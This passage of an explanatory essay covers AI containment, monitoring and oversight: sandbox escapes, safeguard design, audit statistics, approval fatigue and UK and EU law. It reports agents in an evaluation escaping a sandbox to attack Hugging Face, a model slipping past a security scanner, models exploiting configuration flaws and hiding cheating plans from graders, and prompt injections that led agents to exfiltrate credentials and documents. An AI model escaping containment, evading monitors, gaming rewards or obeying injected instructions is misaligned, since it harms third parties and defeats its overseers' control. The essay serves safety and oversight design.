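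This kind of test shortens T from months to hours or days, and it can reveal flaws that no engineer has thought of. But when the model fails to escape, the result is an argument from inability, and it is hard to prove that an ability is absent. The model may also try less hard than an agent with a different task. The test that led to the breach had 898 problems, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Agents that could not succeed legitimately kept looking for other ways. A barrier may hold while a model does solvable tasks but fail when the task is impossible, which is why Anthropic also asks its testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution.

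### Several barriers at once

A second barrier helps most if it fails independently of the first. If two independent barriers each fail 0.02 times a month and both are tested once a year on the same day, each is down 11% of the time, but both are down at once only 1.6% of the time. Anthropic admitted in August that it had been largely relying on a single layer, the configuration of the environment.

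Safeguards offer much less protection when they can fail for the same reason. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined how a typical AI company controls a coding agent that its own engineers use. One of their methods, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find how ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident even when no part has failed. They describe a company in which staff keep granting exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the number of code reviewers unchanged while the agent writes more code. Each decision is reasonable, but all of them come from the same pressure to get work done, so they weaken every safeguard in the same period, and a problem that passes one is likely to pass the next.

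Carlucci and colleagues also warn about the risk when a company replaces its model. The barriers and alarms may be unchanged, but people adjusted them for an agent with different abilities. For a barrier that faces an active opponent, this amounts to a jump in λ that tests of the barrier's parts would not detect. A company could respond by repeating the escape tests for each new model, as it would repeat its tests for dangerous capabilities.

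Their company is a composite built from public documents, and they did not observe anyone at work, so they cannot say how common such drift is. Anthropic has described a related problem in its training. Its automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use for longer.

### What the developers changed

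OpenAI had begun to change its monitoring before it knew about the breach. The model that had posted its results on a public site also got past a security scanner in another task, by taking steps that each looked acceptable. Before restoring limited access to that model, OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with new safeguards, including a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It reported seeing no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access resumed.

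That report appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. The new monitor covered employees' use of one model, whereas the attack came from evaluations that OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not cover. Anthropic had spent the spring tightening security and monitoring its internal coding agents, but it later wrote that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Both developers had given less attention to settings where they believed the barrier was enough.

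Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and also paused some of its training for several weeks. Before resuming internal evaluations, it moved high-risk tests to stronger sandboxes and built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment. The classifier blocks such an action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers now have to verify that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation and monitor the model continuously while it runs. In a review of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found no case in which a model broke out of its sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources, but it found several configuration mistakes that models had used.

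OpenAI has made similar changes but puts more emphasis on what happens after an alert. It now requires monitoring of all training and evaluation in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. In August, it estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. According to IT之家, by November the company also had a central control that can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. A 30-minute review would have been fast enough for the July attack, which took days, but would be too slow for an agent that can do lasting damage in a minute. In that case,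 a guard has to block the action itself.

### A safety case for a training run

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts. Alignment training should make the model less inclined to misbehave, for instance by not rewarding it when it cheats. Containment should stop the attempts that still occur, and monitoring should detect those that get through and pause the run. OpenAI treats safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training, inside or outside the company.

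Combining three safeguards can make unnoticed escapes rare even if none of them is very good on its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model tries to escape in 1 of every 1,000 runs, containment stops 99% of the attempts, and monitoring catches 90% of the rest. If these figures are independent, an unnoticed escape would happen about once in a million runs. Over as many runs as Anthropic reviewed in July, the chance of at least one would be about 13%.

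The figures are unlikely to be independent, however. A model skilled enough to find an unknown flaw in a sandbox may also be better at avoiding a monitor. Training can also make the figures dependent. If the program that assigns rewards penalises a model for writing down a plan to cheat, the model may learn to leave the plan out of its written reasoning and cheat anyway, which would make it both look better aligned and be harder to monitor. The guidelines are meant to prevent this by keeping the model's reasoning hidden from the automated graders. Anthropic found in the spring that configuration mistakes had broken the same principle in a fraction of its runs, and it rebuilt part of its training system to reduce the risk. A safety case would have to provide evidence that such rules exist and are still being followed.

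It would also need evidence about the model's behaviour in settings testers had not planned. In September, Anthropic wrote about its own incidents that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added to its tests a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. OpenAI's November statement goes further than its September guidelines by covering both internal and external use, but it still does not let one safeguard replace the others. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it is less sure of the model's alignment, and it now trains models without live internet access. Once a model is in use and needs wider access, OpenAI relies more on alignment and safeguards around the model.

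### What outsiders can verify

A developer can test its own barriers whenever it likes, but customers, governments and the companies that an escaped agent might attack usually have to take its word that the barriers work. Hugging Face could not have inspected OpenAI's sandbox before the breach and had no reason to think it should.

Published documents help only a little. Carlucci and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of leading developers, together with related reports and laws, with what a complete system of control would need, and found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. For example, the documents name someone who can widen a model's use, but they don't name anyone who can pause or restrict it, even though they describe that power. Carlucci and colleagues point out that the companies may well have such people. But an outsider who had read all the documents could not have said who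 should have stopped OpenAI's test on 27 June.

An audit can go deeper, but only within the limits the developer sets. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the breach, and they published a 91-page analysis. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The observation in May, the alert in June and the first outage all came earlier, so the public depends on OpenAI's own account of the warnings it missed. Auditors also depend on the records. The September guidelines recommend storing transcripts in a form that nobody can alter, which protects an investigation from accidental edits and from an agent that tries to hide what it did.

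Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summary figures and giving the full data in confidence to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. Publishing all the details would help attackers by showing them which activity nobody monitors. The summary figures would include how much activity the monitors cover, how long people take to act on an alert, and the number and age of exceptions to the sandbox rules. An auditor who saw the list of exceptions grow every month would have grounds for concern before anything escaped.

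Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. They could test a sandbox by trying to reach the internet from it on a day they choose, and they could see alerts as they arrive instead of reading about them in a report two months later. Their value depends on whether the developer can keep them away from projects that might embarrass it, and on whether they may tell anyone outside the company what they find. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish can improve its security without giving the public much more reason to trust it.

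Hardware can let outsiders verify some restrictions without seeing how anyone uses the system. Some processors hold a secret key that their owner cannot read. When the computer starts, the processor records a digital fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the record with the key. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved version. The invoice company's bank could use this to confirm that the company is running the approved payment software, with its €500 cap, without learning anything about whom the company pays.

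The signature proves which software the computer loaded, but not that the software is free of flaws. Such a system could have certified that OpenAI's sandbox was the version the company had tested, and the agents would still have escaped from it. Somebody still has to examine the approved version and keep trying to break it. The proof also covers only the machines that provide it. A developer could show outsiders a valid signature from one copy of the model while running a second copy, without the restriction, on other computers.

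## When monitoring can be reduced, and on what evidence

Checking an agent and the barrier around it takes staff time and computing power, so a company will want to know how much of it is worth paying for. When an agent goes wrong, it does damage until somebody notices and stops it, and monitoring shortens that time. Suppose an agent develops a fault h times a year, does c euros of damage a day while the fault lasts, and goes unnoticed for D days on average. The expected loss per year is then

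h × c × D.

Suppose the invoice agent develops a fault once every two years, and the company moves from daily checks to monthly ones. The average fault then runs for about 15 days instead of half a day. If the fault produces one wrong payment a day of up to €500, the change increases the expected loss by at most about €3,600 a year, which is less than the wages of someone who checks every day. If the fault makes every payment worthless, up to the daily cap of €200,000, the same change increases the expected loss by as much as €1.45 million a year.

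### Conditions for checking less

A company that wants to check less has to be right about each part of this formula. The damage needs a limit, such as a prepaid account, and somebody has to test that the limit works. The damage is also smaller if the bank can recall a bad payment. The fault rate h comes from past experience, so it describes the future only while the model, its tools, the suppliers and the fraudsters stay much the same. It also comes from observed behaviour, so it will be too low if the agent recognises checks and behaves better during them. Something also has to reveal a fault eventually, or D has no upper limit.

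| Condition | Possible evidence for the invoice agent | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| The loss is limited and mostly reversible | A prepaid account, and a bank that can recall payments | Someone switches on automatic refills |
| Circumstances are stable | A record of the model version, tools and suppliers | The developer updates the model |
| The limits hold | A weekly test that the software refuses €600 | An engineer changes the payment software |
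| Conduct does not depend on being observed | Clean audits of payments drawn at random after the agent has made them | The agent learns that the audits have stopped |
| Someone will notice a change | Alarms that staff have tested, and a named person who answers them | That person leaves and nobody takes over |

Because the company draws the audit sample after the payments are made, the agent cannot predict which payments will be checked, so it cannot behave well only on those. But if the company stops auditing altogether and the agent finds out, the earlier audit results may no longer apply.

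A company doesn't need equally strong evidence for all five conditions. Weak evidence about the agent's conduct may be enough if the company can comfortably afford to lose everything in the prepaid account, but if the possible loss has no limit, it needs much stronger evidence that the other conditions are met. Noticing a change is itself a kind of monitoring, so a company that meets all five conditions has reduced its monitoring but not ended it. It can stop monitoring entirely only if it would accept the largest possible loss, as someone might who gave an agent only €200.

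### What 3,000 clean audits show

Auditing is the cheapest way to estimate how often the invoice agent makes mistakes. If a share p of all payments is wrong, the chance that n payments drawn at random are all correct is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a clerk audits 3,000 payments and finds no errors. If 0.1% of payments were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. For a sample of n payments with no errors, the bound is about 3/n.

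The agent makes 1,000 payments a day, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean one wrong payment a day. The cap limits each payment to €500, and a wrong payment of average size would cost €150. The true error rate may be much lower, since a perfect agent would also produce 3,000 clean audits.

This is a good reason to stop checking everything. If an audit takes five minutes and a clerk costs €30 an hour, checking all 1,000 payments takes 83 hours of work and costs €2,500 a day. Those checks would save at most €500 a day at the highest error rate that is plausible given the audits.

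The company might go on auditing 2% of payments, or 20 a day, at a cost of €50. If the agent makes one wrong payment a day, the clerk has a 2% chance of auditing each one. The clerk then takes 50 days on average to catch the first error, by which time the agent has lost up to €25,000. There is a 5% chance that the errors go on for about 150 days, at a cost of up to €75,000, before the clerk catches one.

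| Share audited | Clerk's time per day | Average wait for the first catch | Loss by then, at most | Wait for a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 25 minutes | 200 days | €100,000 | about 600 days |
| 2% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 50 days | €25,000 | about 150 days |
| 10% | 8 hours 20 minutes | 10 days | €5,000 | about 29 days |
| 100% | 83 hours | Same day | €500 | Same day |

The average loss before the first catch depends on the share of payments audited, not on how often the agent errs. If a clerk audits one payment in 50, the first wrong payment caught will on average be the fiftieth, whether the agent takes 50 days or half a day to make that many. Sampling works better against a sudden collapse in the agent's accuracy than the 50-day wait suggests, if the clerk audits payments as they go out. A clerk who audits only on Fridays might not notice the collapse for a week,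 which could cost €350,000 at 100 wrong payments a day.

### What the audits leave out

If the developer updates the model, the company has to restart the count, because the 3,000 audits of the old version don't show how the new one behaves. At 20 audits a day, getting back to 3,000 takes 150 days. If updates arrive every 60 days, the company never has more than 1,200 clean audits of any version, and the bound never falls below 0.25%, or two to three wrong payments a day.

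The company can get round this by auditing every payment for the first three days after an update and then returning to 2%. This costs €7,500 each time. An audit of three ordinary days in March will still miss mistakes that the agent makes only in unusual conditions, such as at the end of the financial year.

Clean audits are weaker evidence against harms that are rare but large. Suppose the agent can attach documents to its payment notices, and that once in 100,000 payments it attaches the customer list. At 1,000 payments a day, the company would leak the list three or four times a year. Yet there is a 97% chance that 3,000 audits would include no such case, so the clerk would learn almost nothing about this danger from a clean result. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the clerk would need about 3 million clean audits, or more than eight years of payments,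 so it is far easier to stop the agent from attaching files.

The figures also don't cover errors that the clerk looks at but fails to recognise. If the clerk recognises only a share d of the errors, the bound on the error rate and the average wait must both be divided by d. The programmers in the experiment with silent defects fixed 39% of them. A clerk who recognised the same share of wrong payments could rule out only error rates above about 0.26%, and would take 128 days on average to catch the first. If a fraudster has forged both the bill and the delivery note, and the clerk only compares them, d is zero, and even a long run of clean audits puts no limit on how common this fraud could be.

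The company can estimate d by planting a few false bills in the sample, but the estimate applies only to frauds like the ones it planted. It could also have the clerk call the warehouse about a few payments each month, since a forged document does not change what the warehouse received. Complaints are an unreliable substitute for these checks because, although an unpaid supplier will call, a fraudster who has been paid won't.

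### Approval fatigue

Developers of coding agents have had to decide how much checking to drop, and they have published some data on the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works on the user's computer. When first released, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file or ran most commands. Each request gave the user a chance to review the action and stop it before it happened.

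Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to look harder when a question is less routine.

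Anthropic also tested attention directly. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. They refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% when it appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 89% of the same commands and did not get worse as sessions went on.

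Going by the published counts, adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers blocked only 6 of the 116 it missed. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those, so the result suggests that people tend to miss the same commands as the classifier.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at risk. Anthropic's evidence from ordinary use also favors auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, so the people and their tasks may have differed,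 and a model did the grading.

On this evidence, replacing approval clicks with a classifier reduced human monitoring and probably made the agent safer. But approval clicks from tired users are a poor form of monitoring, and the classifier may still be worse than a careful reviewer. An 11% miss rate is too high for an action that could destroy a company's data. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps.

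In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent cannot make progress. Repeated blocks suggest that the agent is attempting something unusual and that the assumptions behind auto mode may no longer hold. A user who has not already had to approve many routine actions may judge the unusual ones better.

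### Fewer questions inside a sandbox

Anthropic had earlier reduced the number of permission requests by restricting the agent. Its *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which Claude can change files only in chosen folders and connect only to approved servers. Both restrictions are needed, because an agent with an open network connection could send out the user's passwords, and one that could change any file could alter the system to get itself a connection. Within these limits, the agent runs commands without asking for permission.

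Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84% in its internal use. If the agent tries to reach something outside the sandbox, the user learns of it immediately and decides whether to allow it. The 84% figure doesn't measure harm, and the announcement gives no incident figures from before and after sandboxing to support the company's claim that the reduction is safe.

Anthropic writes in its account of containment that "A tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight". This reasoning is sound when the perimeter covers the harm. The same account describes an exercise in February 2026 in which an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that looked routine but included sending login details to an outside address. When the company repeated the instructions 25 times, Claude sent the details 24 times. Asking the employee for approval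 would have helped little, because the employee had given the instructions. Blocking the connection, or access to the file with the login details, would have worked regardless of what anyone intended.

In another Anthropic case, data left through a connection that the restrictions allowed. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to be able to contact the company's servers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could make the agent use that connection to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software allowed the upload because the destination was on its approved list. Anthropic has since limited the connection to requests that carry the session's own credentials. An invoice agent that can pay any account at an approved bank has the same weakness, because the account could belong to an attacker.

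Restricting an agent can make it harder to monitor. Cowork originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolated it from the rest of the user's files. This also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their employees' computers. Anthropic lets administrators export logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs can also miss an attack. If an agent follows instructions in a hostile document and sends data through an approved tool, an auditor will see only a successful, authorised request in the log.

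Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. This may explain why some users turn off the checks instead. Anthropic reported in August that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests. A company that reduces monitoring because it has a sandbox should check that its staff are using the sandbox.

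### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people's supervision changes as they get used to an agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work between a user message and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

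Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes off course. If this is right, users moved from checking every action to following the work as a whole, as we would expect if they had found that individual approvals achieved little.

The figures fit that reading but don't establish it. An interruption shows that a user was paying attention at that moment, but not how closely they were watching during the other 91% of turns. Some interruptions have little to do with safety. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the product's default settings push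 new users towards manual approval.

Other figures in the study suggest that people did give up some supervision. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. A person is unlikely to watch closely for that long, because attention fades quickly when a display shows little activity.

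Part of the job of noticing problems has moved from people to the agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but it doesn't protect against mistakes the agent makes confidently. The study also does not show whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

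Whether monitoring fell depends on whether people or software do it. With the sandbox, people check less because some actions have become impossible, and they are still notified when the agent tries to cross the boundary. With auto mode, software checks more and people check less. Experienced users approved fewer actions individually and interrupted more often, but nobody measured how closely they watched the rest of the time. In all three cases, someone or something still observes the agent. The data on experienced users exist only because Anthropic collects information on how people use its product, and the company concludes that developers should invest more in monitoring after release.

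In the study's sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic warns that it tended to mark human involvement where there was none. The 0.8% is also an average across very different agents. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change before it matters and undo it afterwards, whereas an agent can't take back an email it has sent to a customer.

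Anthropic argues that rules should focus on whether people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene when it matters, rather than require them to approve every action. The company sells agents and gains from fewer interruptions, but its experiment with the dangerous commands supports not requiring approval for every action. The standard it proposes instead is harder to apply, because someone has to decide what counts as being able to intervene.

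### When nobody could intervene in time

In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid says that people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill to do so. They need enough time to understand what the system is about to do, not just to press a button. Some of their knowledge must come from outside the system, as a judge's knowledge of the law does when software recommends a sentence. Otherwise, they may simply click "OK" and have only the illusion of control.

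The clerk who audits invoices has time to act, since the bank can sometimes recall a payment. But if the agent also prepared the file that shows why each bill is genuine, the clerk lacks independent knowledge, and could get it by asking the warehouse. Someone supervising a coding agent that runs several commands a second may have the knowledge and skill to check them but not the time.

McDermid argues that where people lack any of the three, they have to control the system before it starts, by deciding whether to let it operate at all. They then need enough confidence that it will be safe, ethical and legal. He distinguishes two cases according to what happens when the system stops.

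If stopping is harmless, designers can build in an automatic off switch. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically suspend trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The designers then have to show that the switch detects trouble reliably and acts fast enough, which is a narrower task than showing that the system never goes wrong. The invoice agent's switch could freeze payments when one supplier's monthly total doubles, and the company could test it with made-up payments before relying on it.

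If stopping is dangerous, the system has to keep working until it reaches a state of minimum risk. A self-driving car may need to keep driving for a few tens of seconds to pull over, while a ship may need several days to reach port. McDermid considers this the hardest case to support with evidence, because the system has to operate safely even though part of it has failed. An agent that pays wages is closer to this case than one that pays suppliers. Freezing it on payday leaves employees without money, so a safe design might pay everyone the same amount as last month and leave corrections to a person.

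By this argument, unmonitored operation can be justified, but the less people can do during operation, the stronger the evidence beforehand has to be. McDermid adds that the off switch is more complicated for systems that learn and adapt while in use. He doesn't say how long the original confidence lasts, and a new model or a new kind of fraud could end it.

### Cars that nobody has to watch

British law takes a similar approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving". A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel this way safely and legally. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024), part of the official explanatory notes, concludes that a vehicle does not qualify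 if it needs someone to monitor it for safety or legality.

The Act therefore requires the manufacturer to prove that the vehicle is safe without a human monitoring it. A statement of safety principles sets the standard, and it must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is stricter than Anthropic's comparison for auto mode, which was with an average user clicking through requests. For invoices, the Act's standard would mean comparing the agent with a careful, competent clerk.

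The test applies to particular locations and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways in dry weather and fail in a snowy village. An authorisation has to state where and when the vehicle meets the test. A company could do the same for its agent. The agent could handle repeat bills without review if the company had paid the supplier for years, while a person still approved the first bill from any new supplier.

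Some vehicles will have a person on board who must be ready to take over when the car signals. The government must set requirements aimed at giving that person enough time to prepare, and at ensuring that the car operates safely if the person does nothing. This provision allows for people who have stopped paying attention, and it writes McDermid's minimum-risk state into law.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, monitoring continues even when the driver no longer has a duty to watch. For each authorised vehicle, an organisation must take general responsibility for ensuring that it still passes the test. Where nobody on board is in charge, the government can license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Ministers can suspend an authorisation while they investigate a suspected breach. The Act also includes a general monitoring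 duty and a duty concerning incidents. In the terms used for the invoice agent, it drops continuous human monitoring of each journey but keeps several ways to notice that the evidence has gone out of date.

These arrangements are largely untried. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but its regulatory scheme for automated vehicles was not yet in force in the version current to 12 June 2026.

### High-risk systems in the EU

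Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, whereas a British vehicle fails the self-driving test if someone has to watch it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not say that people must review every decision, so auditing a sample could probably satisfy it where errors are small and reversible. But when a system identifies people from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control.

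The experiment with dangerous commands suggests that two people who have both stopped paying attention would add little protection. Article 14 addresses this danger in general terms by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on a system's output. But awareness is a weak remedy. The programmers who missed silent defects had been told beforehand that the automatic checks were incomplete.

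The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk AI systems to "actively and systematically" gather and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers*. The effort must be proportionate to the risks and the technology. The European Commission's *Recital 155* explains that this monitoring lets providers correct problems in good time and is key to dealing with systems that keep learning after release. A provider could therefore let its customers check less as evidence accumulates, but it could not stop collecting the evidence.

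An agent that pays suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness generally would be. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules on classification, human oversight and logs until 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law, such as some medical devices. The duty to monitor after release applies only to high-risk systems, so it can have little practical effect until the classification rules apply.

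Systems already on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030. Under this exemption, an unchanged design is a reason to require less. For a credit-scoring system, the design is only part of what has to stay the same, because the applicants, the economy and the ways people try to deceive the system can also change.
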